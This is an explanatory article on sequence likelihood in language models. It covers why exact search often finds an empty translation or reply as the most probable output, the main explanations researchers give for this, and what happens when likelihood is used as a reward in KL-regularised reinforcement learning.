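# Sequence likelihood as a measure of quality and as a reward for language models

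## How a language model scores a whole text

A language model is a program that computes how probable a piece of text is. Chatbots, translation systems and coding assistants use these probabilities to write text one small piece at a time. The same probabilities also give a number for any complete text, called its sequence likelihood. This number can serve as a measure of quality, assuming that the more probable of two translations, for example, is the better one. Translation systems relied on this assumption for years by searching for their most probable output, and around 2025 several research groups began to use likelihood as a reward in training.

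Sequence likelihood has a poor record as a measure of quality for the highest-scoring outputs. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that the most probable neural machine translation (NMT) output was empty for more than half the sentences in one test set. Breaking the score into its parts helps explain how a sensible model can rank an empty translation above every real one.

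### Tokens, and why the score only falls

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given an input and the output so far, the model computes a number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into positive probabilities that add up to one. The end-of-sequence token stands for no text, and the output is complete when it appears. The length is not otherwise fixed in advance, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of methods for generating text.

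The chain rule of probability joins the steps together. The probability of a whole output y, given an input x, is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on up to and including the end-of-sequence token. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

```
log p(y | x) = log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + ... + log p(yT | x, y1, ..., yT-1)
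```

This sum is the sequence log-likelihood. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the same formula for today's models that Stahlberg and Byrne gave for translation systems. Dividing the sum by T, the number of tokens, gives the average log-likelihood.

Suppose a model translates the German greeting "Guten Morgen." with these invented probabilities (the logarithms are natural ones):

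| Token | Probability | Logarithm | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| morning | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.92 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 | −1.02 |
| end-of-sequence | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.07 |

The running total never rises, because a probability is at most one and its logarithm is therefore at most zero. Stahlberg and Byrne add that the softmax never produces a probability of exactly one, so even a near-certain token lowers the total slightly. Their search for the most probable output depends on this, because once a partial output scores below some finished output, no continuation can raise its score.

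A longer finished output can score higher than a shorter one, because the end-of-sequence token adds its own deduction. The model in the example could end its output straight after "Good". If the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 0.01 at that point, the finished output "Good" has a probability of 0.005 and a score of −5.3, far below the −1.07 of the full greeting. A long text can score well only if nearly all of its deductions are small. The empty output has only one deduction, for the end-of-sequence token.

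### The mode and the typical sample

A model's most probable complete output is called the mode, and it can be very unlike what the model usually produces. For example, if a weighted coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, since heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence turns up about once in 38,000 attempts. Sequences with exactly ten tails turn up in about 13% of attempts because there are about 17 trillion of them, even though each one is some 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads.

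Probability spreads over many texts in a similar way when an input allows many good outputs. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, decoding searches for the mode.) On sentences held out from the training data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala on text from another domain, they covered less than 1%. For 87.3% of the Sinhala sentences in this second test, all 1,000 English translations were different. When probability is spread this thin, the mode has very little of it and may look nothing like the rest of the distribution.

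Getting an output from these probabilities requires a decoding method. Checking every possible output is infeasible. Stahlberg and Byrne note that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which is quick but can miss a probable text that begins with an improbable token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each with every possible token, and keeps only the most probable results. According to Xiao and Zhu, that number is usually two to five for large language models. Both methods are meant to find the most probable output, the mode, but neither is guaranteed to, and a failure to find it is called a search error.

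Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, rather than searching for the mode, and stops when it draws the end-of-sequence token. Over many draws, each complete output therefore appears in proportion to its sequence likelihood. Working systems usually adjust this slightly. Some exclude the least probable tokens at each step, and many lower a setting called the temperature, which shifts probability toward the most probable tokens. Xiao and Zhu report that sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended writing because its outputs are more varied.

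### A toy model

A language model can produce excellent samples even when its mode, the single most likely output, is useless. For example, a model small enough to check by hand might have 4,093 possible outputs for a certain input. One is empty, and the other 4,092 are equally good texts of 12 tokens each, counting the end-of-sequence token.

| Output | How many | Probability of each | Sequence log-likelihood | Probability together |
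|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| Good text | 4,092 | 0.000244 | −8.3 | 0.999 |

The empty output is about four times as probable as any one good text, so it is the mode. Yet a sample from this model is good 99.9% of the time. The empty output takes a single deduction of 6.9. A good text takes 12 deductions that average 0.69, the cost of a token with a probability of one half, and those come to more. (Ranking by average log-likelihood would put the good texts first here, though that correction repairs only some cases.)

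The toy model is a simple case of an argument in *MAP's not dead yet*. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) showed that a model can fit the distribution behind its training data perfectly, produce good samples nearly all the time, and still have a degenerate mode. They call an output like the empty one a low-entropy distractor. It is rare overall but more probable than any one good output, because the good outputs divide their probability among many wordings.

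The toy figure of one empty output in a thousand is probably too high for most sentences and about right for some. The translation models that Eikema and Aziz tested produced an empty output at least once in 1,000 samples for between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences. For those sentences, the average was 1.2 empty outputs per 1,000 samples.

The toy model makes sampling look better than it is, because everything the model can write is good, whereas real samples vary in quality. On METEOR, an automatic measure of agreement with a human translation, Eikema and Aziz recorded an average of 22.4 for single samples across their six translation directions on the test text, against 28.6 for beam search. Likelihood may therefore carry information about quality even when the mode is bad. Greedy decoding would also do well on the toy model. The end-of-sequence token has a probability of 0.001 at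 the first step, so some other token is more likely unless the good texts begin with at least 999 different tokens.

### What "biased" means

Calling likelihood biased can be misleading. In statistics, an estimator is biased if it misses the true value on average. Likelihood measures how often an exact text would occur, and the toy model's probabilities may all be correct. For example, if one in a thousand of the human translators behind its training data left the page blank, then 0.001 is the correct probability of a blank translation.

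A score is a biased measure of quality if it rises or falls with something else while quality stays the same. The best-known example is length bias, where the score changes with the length of the text. The number of acceptable wordings can also bias the score. An answer with one natural phrasing tends to score higher than an equally good answer that people could phrase in many ways.

Eikema and Aziz make a related point when they write, in statistical terms, that the mode is "not an unbiased summary" of what the model has learned. In their example, a short mode does not imply that the model underestimates the average length of a translation. The term "model error" causes similar confusion. Stahlberg and Byrne use it for cases where a model ranks an empty translation above a proper one, and by that definition the toy model makes 4,092 errors. It makes none under the definition of Yoshida and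 colleagues, who use the term for a poor fit to the data. Stahlberg and Byrne's meaning is the useful one for judging a score because it concerns how outputs are ranked, whatever the cause.

### From a score to a reward

A biased score does limited harm when people use it to choose among a few finished candidates. It can do more harm in training, because the model itself changes to suit the score. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a rule assigns each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that pursuing reward alone inevitably collapses the model's varied distribution into a degenerate one.

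The standard brake uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. A KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) lowers the training objective as the trained model's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. Writing q for the trained model, p for the reference model and r for the reward, all for the same input, training tries to maximise

```
average of r(y) over outputs y from q  −  β · KL(q ‖ p)

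where KL(q ‖ p) = average of log( q(y) / p(y) ) over outputs y from q
```

The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this penalty keeps the model near the kind of output on which a learned reward is accurate, and preserves variety in its output.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model, or optimal policy, is

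```
q*(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z
```

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the optimum is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward / β). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from little more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and a short version of the argument goes as follows. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( q\*(y) / p(y) ) + β log Z. Substitute that into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

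```
β log Z  −  β · KL(q ‖ q*)
```

The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals q\* and negative otherwise, so q\* is the unique best choice. Dymetman traces the formula back through control theory and statistical physics, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and Perez interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

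With any reward function, the formula gives zero probability to an output that the reference model cannot produce, however high that output's reward. The formula also puts the reward inside an exponential, so when β is small, modest differences in reward become very large differences in probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the reference model can produce.

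If the toy model is the reference, β is 0.1, and every good text gets a reward of 1 and the empty output 0, each good text gains a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, relative to the empty output. At the optimum, the probability of the empty output falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 22 million. If the rewards are swapped, it rises to about 96%, so the high probability that the reference model gives to good texts offers almost no protection against a reward that favours the wrong output. The formula gives the direction in which training moves the model, but each update goes only part of the way toward the optimum, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

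Researchers have used likelihood as the reward r in three ways. A self-likelihood reward is based on the probability a model assigns to its own output, and He and colleagues list versions ranging from the product of the token probabilities to the average log-likelihood. A known-answer likelihood reward is based on the probability a model assigns, after its own reasoning, to an answer supplied with the data, as in Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, and in *GeneralThinker* (2026). A log-ratio reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an output to the reference model's, which Rafailov and colleagues obtained by solving the formula above for the reward.

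## The most probable output is often empty

Before 2019, researchers had no practical way to check whether beam search was missing a translation model's most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne then introduced an exact search method. It is too slow for everyday translation, but when it finishes, its result is certain to be the most probable output.

### How exact search works

The search starts with a translation found by beam search. Its score is a lower bound on the score of the mode, since the mode is at least as probable as any other output. The program then searches depth first, extending one partial output token by token until that output ends or its score falls below the bound. Further tokens can only lower the score, so once a partial output falls below the bound, the program can rule out every output that begins with it. The program then backs up to the last point with an untried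 token and continues from there. Whenever it completes an output that scores above the bound, that score becomes the new bound.

The "Guten Morgen." example shows how much this saves. Beam search finds "Good morning." with a probability of 0.342, or a score of −1.07. The exact search then takes these steps:

1. At the first position, "Good" has a probability of 0.50 and survives. If no other token there exceeds 0.342, the program drops them all, including the end-of-sequence token and therefore the empty output.
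2. After "Good", the token "morning" brings the product to 0.40. All the other continuations share 0.10 between them, so none can reach 0.342.
3. After "Good morning", the full stop brings the product to 0.36, and the alternatives share 0.04.
4. After the full stop, the end-of-sequence token gives 0.342 again, and the alternatives share 0.018.

The search has nothing left to explore, so "Good morning." must be the mode. The proof took four runs of the model, each giving the probabilities of every possible next token.

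Longer sentences take more work because even good translations of them have low probabilities. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), gives the example of a search that has found a complete translation with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The search can then discard any partial output with a lower probability. The probabilities of partial outputs of the same length add up to at most one, so fewer than 5,000 of them can be above 1 in 5,000 at any given length, which is few enough for a computer to check.

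The empty output helps keep the search short. Stahlberg and Byrne's program tries the end-of-sequence token first at every position, so it scores the empty output before any other. If the empty output has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the search has to consider fewer than 10,000 partial outputs of any one length, however long the sentence is.

*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) later measured how much computation it takes to find the most probable output, using four translation models. About half of the sentences needed no more than 1,000 runs of the model. Some needed around 100,000, and all needed fewer than a million.

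### Half of the translations were empty

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on 2,169 English sentences from a standard news test set, with a model that translated them into German. They judged the results with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by counting the words and short word sequences they share with a human translation. Output that is too short also gets a lower score.

| Search method | Empty outputs | Sentences where it missed the mode | BLEU | Length relative to human translation |
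|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0% | 73.6% | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam search, 10 partial outputs | 0.0% | 57.7% | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 51.8% | 0.0% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

The mode was the empty output for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search never produced an empty output, so it missed the mode for all of them. They make up most of the 57.7% of sentences where beam search missed the mode, and the rest, about 6% of all sentences, had a non-empty mode. When beam search kept 100 partial outputs instead of 10, it took ten times as long and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

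Beam search computes the probability of the empty output at the first step, but usually discards it because ten one-token beginnings are more probable. The full translations that grow from those beginnings end up with much lower scores than the empty output. Yoshida points out that a small change would keep the empty output from being lost. If the program kept a finished version of every partial output it considered, it would find an empty mode even with a beam of one, without extra runs of the model. Nobody makes this change because the empty output isn't what they want.

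The problem occurred in several types of network. Stahlberg and Byrne found empty modes for 47.7% of sentences with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time, and for 41.2% with SliceNet, a convolutional network. The 51.8% came from the base Transformer, the design that most language models now use. A larger and more carefully tuned Transformer had the best BLEU score of the four, 31.7 with beam search, and the lowest rate of empty modes, 25.8%. But the base Transformer had more empty modes than the LSTM and SliceNet, even though its BLEU score was higher than both of theirs.

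Sentence length mattered a great deal. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the mode was empty almost every time.

Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty outputs by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence. The most probable translations that met this requirement were still too short, with a cluster at 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source. They concluded that empty translations were the extreme case of a general bias towards short output, which a minimum length could not fix. The test covered only 73.0% of the sentences, because they abandoned any sentence that took more than a day on one processor. The minimum length made the search much slower because it could no longer use the empty output as a bound.

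### Larger models and other bad modes

Yoshida and colleagues applied the same search to five models, three of them far larger than the translation systems of 2019. Memory was the main obstacle, because a Transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. Some searches ran hundreds of tokens deep and would have needed a copy of those results at each level. The team instead stored only the newest token's results at each level and rebuilt the full set when the search returned to try another branch.

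One of the five models translated Chinese news sentences into English. Another was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained further to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story. The other three had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each. They were LLaMA-7B, a general model from Meta that was not trained to follow instructions, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two models built from it that were. All three received the same 1,000 instructions.

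| Model | Inputs | Inputs with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 2,002 | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 1,571 | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

(The 57.7% for Chinese–English translation matches the beam search error rate for English–German only by coincidence.)

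An empty output from Guanaco typically had a probability of about 1 in 400,000. Yet for one prompt in 13, it was more probable than any single non-empty output.

The most probable output was empty most often for LLaMA-7B, so size alone did not remove the problem. Its high rate may partly reflect its training on web pages, where a text may well stop after something that looks like an instruction. Alpaca and Guanaco were trained on examples that always contained a full answer, and their rates were much lower. This suggests that the kind of training matters more than the number of parameters, although three models from one family are a small sample.

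The rate of empty modes also depended on the prompt. LLaMA-7B's non-empty modes were mostly replies to factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts with empty modes tended to be open-ended. In Yoshida's two examples from Alpaca, the mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble when the instruction was to recite the Declaration of Independence, but it was empty when the instruction was to write a short paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University. A good paragraph about the university could be much shorter than 151 tokens, so length cannot fully explain why some modes are empty.

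In the translation and story models, emptiness was the only serious defect that Yoshida and colleagues saw in the modes. The 7-billion-parameter models had others:

- For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder tag reading "nooutput". The tag occurs 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples.
- Guanaco's mode was often a phrase copied from the prompt.
- LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated all or part of the prompt. When Yoshida blocked the empty output and searched again, 17.2% of the modes were a scrap of code from LaTeX, a typesetting system.

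In random samples of ten non-empty modes from each model, Yoshida rated nine of Alpaca's and eight of Guanaco's as high quality, though some of Guanaco's contained factual errors. Filtering out empty outputs would therefore have helped these two models considerably, but for LLaMA-7B it would have replaced them with other bad outputs.

### The most probable output of a given length

A mode can be bad because one odd output sits on top of many good ones, or because probable outputs are bad in general. To find out which, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of exactly a given number of tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model gave these results:

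| Required length | Log-likelihood | Most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 tokens | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 tokens | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 10 tokens | −10.63 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. |
| 12 tokens | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The 12-token translation is accurate and fluent, and the empty output is only about five times as probable. The 12-token translation also scores higher than the 8-token and 10-token translations, so the score does not always fall as length increases among non-empty outputs.

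This pattern was common. In a random sample of 30 story endings of fixed length, all were grammatical and relevant to the story, although Yoshida had worried that GPT-2's endings would just repeat one word. The translation results were slightly weaker. For ten randomly chosen sentences with an empty mode, eight of the most probable 12-token translations were grammatical. Most of the failures seemed to come from squeezing too much content into too few tokens, since human translations of these sentences were 25 to 35 tokens long.

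Yoshida and colleagues did not search beyond 12 tokens, because a search with a fixed length can't use the empty output's probability as a bound and needs far more computation. Twelve tokens are enough for a typical story ending but too few for most news sentences. The researchers did not run the test on LLaMA-7B, Alpaca or Guanaco.

The earlier English–German experiments give some evidence about longer translations. Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable translation with the same length as the beam search output. These translations scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. When they used the length of the human translation instead, the score rose to 37.9. These tests covered only 48.3% of the sentences, so the scores are not comparable with the 30.3 for the full set. BLEU is also a weaker measure of fluency than reading the translations, but the most probable translation of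 a sensible length was still about as good as the beam search output.

This is compatible with the failure of the minimum length. A minimum still allows outputs of many different lengths, and the shorter ones tend to be more likely. With a fixed length, all the outputs being compared are equally long. In these translation and story models, then, likelihood was a poor guide to the right length but a reasonable guide to the best wording at a given length.

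### Tasks where the mode is rarely empty

Morphological inflection is the task of producing the correct form of a word. For example, given the German noun *Bruder* (brother) and the label "genitive plural", a model should spell out *Brüder* letter by letter. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) looked for cases in 90 languages where a model's most probable output for this task is empty. They used Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the most probable partial output and stops when the most probable candidate is complete.

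With a Transformer, the mode was never empty in any language. Greedy decoding missed the mode for only 0.68% of words, and beam search with ten partial outputs essentially never missed it. The mode typically had a probability of about 54%. The empty string typically had a probability of about 1 in 700, which is higher than in Yoshida's translation model. So an empty output can be fairly probable but still not be the mode if one correct answer has most of the probability.

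Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older type of statistical model. Its most probable output was empty for 2.03% of words on average, and for 8.65% in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples. The rate was highest, at 81.25%, for Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples. Too little training data can evidently make the most probable output empty even when a task has one right answer, although the Transformer did not produce empty outputs in the same languages.

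Correcting grammatical errors gives similar results, even though the outputs are whole sentences. Stahlberg and colleagues found that beam search always reached the mode when it kept more than ten partial outputs, and that increasing the beam further did not lower the quality of the corrections. On average, the most probable correction had about 40% of the total probability. The grammar and translation models in this study had the same Transformer design, so the difference in their results came from the task and its data.

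### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published an exact mode search on a language model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the modes of current chatbots are empty. The largest models with published rates of empty modes seem to be the 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

The closest recent work, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025), used a depth-first search on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters to solve ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The search finds every output with a probability above a threshold, such as 9%. If it finds any, the most probable one is the mode for that version of the puzzle. The paper reports how many puzzles were solved, but not how often the mode was empty. Most of the puzzles have one correct answer, so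 they resemble inflection more than open-ended writing, and a low rate of empty modes would not be surprising.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a way to calculate upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response satisfies a rule. The method always expands the most probable unfinished response, much like Dijkstra's algorithm, so the first complete response it selects is the mode. The paper uses this search to narrow the limits, not to study modes.

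Studies of newer models tend to use approximate methods. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested eight decoding methods on Qwen and Olmo models. Two of the methods aim to find the most probable output, but neither could show that this output is empty. The first draws up to 32 samples and keeps the most probable. If an empty output had a probability of 1 in 10,000, as in LLaMA-7B, it would appear among 32 samples only about 0.3% of the time. The second is beam search with at most three partial outputs and a correction for length, which reduces the advantage of short outputs.

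Partially checking whether a model's most probable output is empty would take little compute if its probabilities are public. A single run gives the probability of an empty reply, and finding one answer with a higher probability would prove that the most probable output is not empty. Failing to find such an answer would not prove that it is empty unless the search was exact.

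## Why the most probable output can be bad

The most probable output, called the mode, is bad whenever some bad output is more probable than every good one. A full explanation has to cover both why the bad output is more probable than seems right, perhaps 1 in 10,000 for an empty translation, and why every good output is even less probable. Most of the explanations that researchers have offered since 2016 cover only one of these. Some attribute the problem to flaws in the model, which would mean that a better model has a better mode, while others would apply even to a perfect model.

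### Many good wordings

Yoshida and colleagues put numbers on the low-entropy distractor argument. Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally likely, and M bad outputs, also equally likely. A share ε of the training examples is bad. A perfectly trained model reproduces these frequencies exactly:

```
probability of each good output  =  (1 − ε) / N
probability of each bad output   =  ε / M

a bad output is the mode when       ε / M  >  (1 − ε) / N
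which is the same as                ε  >  M / (M + N)
```

A very short sentence might have 20 good translations. If there are also 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 10/30, so a bad output becomes the mode only if more than a third of the examples are bad. The abstract of a scientific paper has far more acceptable versions. Yoshida and colleagues assume 2^100, the number a writer could produce by choosing between two wordings at each of 100 places. With the same 10 bad outputs, the threshold drops to about 7.9 × 10^−30. Even one bad example in a trillion is far above that, so the perfect model would have a bad mode, although sampling from it would give a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

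By this argument, bad modes should become more common as the number of good outputs grows. Longer sentences have more good translations, and in the Chinese–English model that Yoshida and colleagues searched, the mode was empty more often for longer source sentences. The probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, but not fast enough to prevent this. If each extra token reduces the probability of a typical good translation by a third, the probability of the empty output must also fall by a third per token to stay below it.

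Stahlberg and colleagues measured the number of good outputs more directly. For test sentences that several people had translated or corrected, they counted the edits needed to turn one person's version into another's, relative to sentence length. People disagreed much more about translations than about grammar corrections. For the English–German sentences, the model's 100 most probable outputs tended to have a lower total probability when people disagreed more (rank correlation −0.53).

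Noise can also make the mode better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A typical sample from a perfect model of this collection has about ten mistakes, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this probability as 10^−100, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no mistakes. Whether the mode is better or worse than a typical sample therefore depends on whether the errors are all different or all alike.

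The argument explains why a bad output needs only a tiny probability to be the most probable one, but its main weakness is that it doesn't explain where that probability comes from. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every training pair with an empty side, and their English–German models still produced empty translations for about half of the test sentences with a very wide beam. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their story model also made empty endings too probable for such clean data. They suspect that the extra training on stories did not fully overwrite what GPT-2 had learned about where texts end. In these cases, the probability did not come from noise in the data.

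### Copied source sentences

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) examined two standard training sets, English–German and English–French. In 1.1% to 2.0% of the sentence pairs, the supposed translation was largely a copy of the English source. Such errors are common in text collected automatically from the web.

A copy of the source sentence can score higher than a good translation because it loses log-probability almost entirely at the start. The English–French model gave the first copied word a low probability, which matched the rate of copies in the training data, but after about three copied words it gave almost all the probability to further copying. A good translation loses log-probability wherever there is a choice of wording. With a copy rate of 1%, the copy's initial loss is 4.6, and a translation that loses 0.4 per token has lost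 more than that after 12 tokens.

To test whether copies cause bad translations, Ott and colleagues trained models on a clean English–German set in which they had replaced a random share of the translations with copies of the source sentence. With 1% copies, beam search that kept 20 partial outputs lost 3.3 BLEU points. With 10% copies, beam search lost more than half of its BLEU score at every width. Only greedy decoding avoided this loss, because it never chooses the improbable first word of a copy. On the full, noisy training set, filtering out poor sentence pairs and blocking copies in the output removed much of the harm from wide beams.

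Ott and colleagues pointed out that even a perfect model could fail in the same way if no single good translation is more probable than a copy. But they also found that their models were imperfect, spreading probability over too many different outputs. Two people's French translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU score of 44.5 when compared with each other, while two samples from the model scored only 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. This spread leaves less probability for each good output, so a bad one is more likely to be the most probable.

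### Scoring one token at a time

Some researchers attribute bad high-probability outputs to label bias, a problem caused by the way language models assign probabilities. The probabilities of the next tokens add up to one at every step, so the probabilities of all the ways to complete a partial output also add up to one. If a model gives a partial output too much probability, later steps can only divide the excess among the completions and can't remove it.

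*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) illustrates why the most probable output can be bad with a simple system that reads and translates the French phrase "un hélicoptère" one word at a time.

| First word | Second word | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.6) | helicopter (0.6) | 0.36 |
| a (0.6) | chopper (0.3) | 0.18 |
| a (0.6) | whirlybird (0.1) | 0.06 |
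| an (0.4) | autogyro (1.0) | 0.40 |

When the system has read only "un", it can't predict whether the English noun will start with a vowel, so 0.4 is a reasonable probability for "an". The next French word shows that "an" is probably wrong, but the 0.4 is already fixed. "Autogyro" is the only available noun that fits after "an", so it receives all of that probability, while the three nouns that fit after "a" share the other 0.6. "An autogyro" becomes the most probable translation, although greedy decoding would still choose "a helicopter". If the system had read both French words first, and "autogyro" were the right translation one time in 100, "an" would have had a probability of only 0.01.

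The same problem affects current systems that force a model's output to follow a format by ruling out invalid tokens at each step. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a model that writes three random binary digits, with a rule that exactly one of them must be a 1. The sequences 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. If the system applies the rule one digit at a time, 100 gets 1/2, because the first digit is a 1 half the time and the other two must then be 0s. The other two sequences get 1/4 each.

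Murray and Chiang argue that ending a translation too early resembles choosing a word that has only one possible continuation, because nothing can follow the end-of-sequence token. In one of their examples, the empty translation scored −10.1. The correct translation, "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", had already fallen below that score by the third step. To rank the correct translation higher, the model would have had to give the end-of-sequence token a lower probability at the first step than it gave the whole correct translation.

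The best objection is that a translation model reads the whole source sentence before it writes anything. Murray and Chiang acknowledge this, but say that the model can still misjudge a partial output, and they expect the problem to be more visible in models with less training data. A recent mathematical result also suggests that predicting one token at a time is not in itself the cause. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that models that predict the next token correspond one to one with models that give each whole sequence a single score. In principle, then, a next-token model can represent any ranking of outputs that a whole-sequence model can, though it may not learn the right ranking from limited data.

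Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, give a reason why it might not. Their argument goes as follows:

1. To rank a long correct output above a short wrong one, the model has to give the whole long output a higher probability.
2. Training works on one token at a time. At the first position, it only has to make the correct first token more probable than the wrong one.
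3. Once the correct token is well ahead, training gains little by increasing the gap. Regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, then stops the gap from growing.
4. Every later token lowers the score of the long output further, especially when there are many correct ways to continue. If the output is long enough, these deductions cancel the lead from the first position.

They tested this on artificial data. Each sequence was either a single 0, with a probability of 0.40, or a 1 followed by more digits. The sequence of all 1s had a probability of 0.54 whatever its length, so it was always the most probable sequence. Without regularisation, a token-by-token model learned the correct order. With enough regularisation, it ranked the single 0 first, even though it still gave 1 a higher probability than 0 as the first digit. With moderate regularisation, it got the order wrong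 for every length above two.

This shows how training can create a bias towards short outputs that is absent from the data. The explanation has limits, however, since the bias disappeared without regularisation. Sountsov and Sarawagi accept that a model with unlimited data and capacity would represent sequences of every length correctly.

### Label smoothing and the end-of-sequence token

Shi and colleagues looked at two training choices. One is label smoothing, a common way to keep a model from becoming overconfident. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1. With label smoothing at the usual setting of 0.1, the target is 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is divided among the other tokens in the vocabulary.

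This makes little difference to a single token but adds up over a sentence. In the German–English model without label smoothing, human translations had an average log-likelihood of −0.40 per token. A 20-token translation would score about −8.0, higher than the empty output's −8.94. With label smoothing, the average fell to −0.51, so the same translation would score about −10.2, lower than the empty output's −9.41. Label smoothing therefore reduced the length at which a typical human translation becomes less probable than the empty output from about 22 tokens to about 18.

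The other choice is to end every translation with the same token, whatever its length. The model uses one learned vector for this end-of-sequence token at every position. The token has to be very probable at the end of a sentence and very improbable at the start, but what the model learns about endings partly carries over to the first position. In the smoothed German–English model, the empty translation had a log-likelihood of −9.41, while the least probable first token had −17.67. The end-of-sequence token should have been close to that minimum, since no training translation was empty.

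Shi and colleagues therefore gave the model 512 different end-of-sequence tokens, one for each length. For example, a translation of five tokens had to end with the token for length five. The token for length zero never appeared in training. The table shows the results for 200 German sentences with a beam size of 512.

| Training method | Empty outputs | Log-likelihood of the empty output | Length relative to human translation |
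|---|---|---|---|
| One end-of-sequence token, label smoothing | 52.5% | −9.41 | 0.26 |
| One end-of-sequence token, no label smoothing | 43.0% | −8.94 | 0.35 |
| One token per length, label smoothing | 2.5% | −30.7 | 0.74 |

Removing label smoothing eliminated fewer than a fifth of the empty outputs, while using separate end tokens eliminated nearly all of them. The separate tokens were exempt from label smoothing, which may have helped a little. The translations were still about a quarter shorter than human ones, so the shared end token explains empty outputs much better than it explains short outputs in general. Shi and colleagues did not report whether using separate end tokens improved translation quality.

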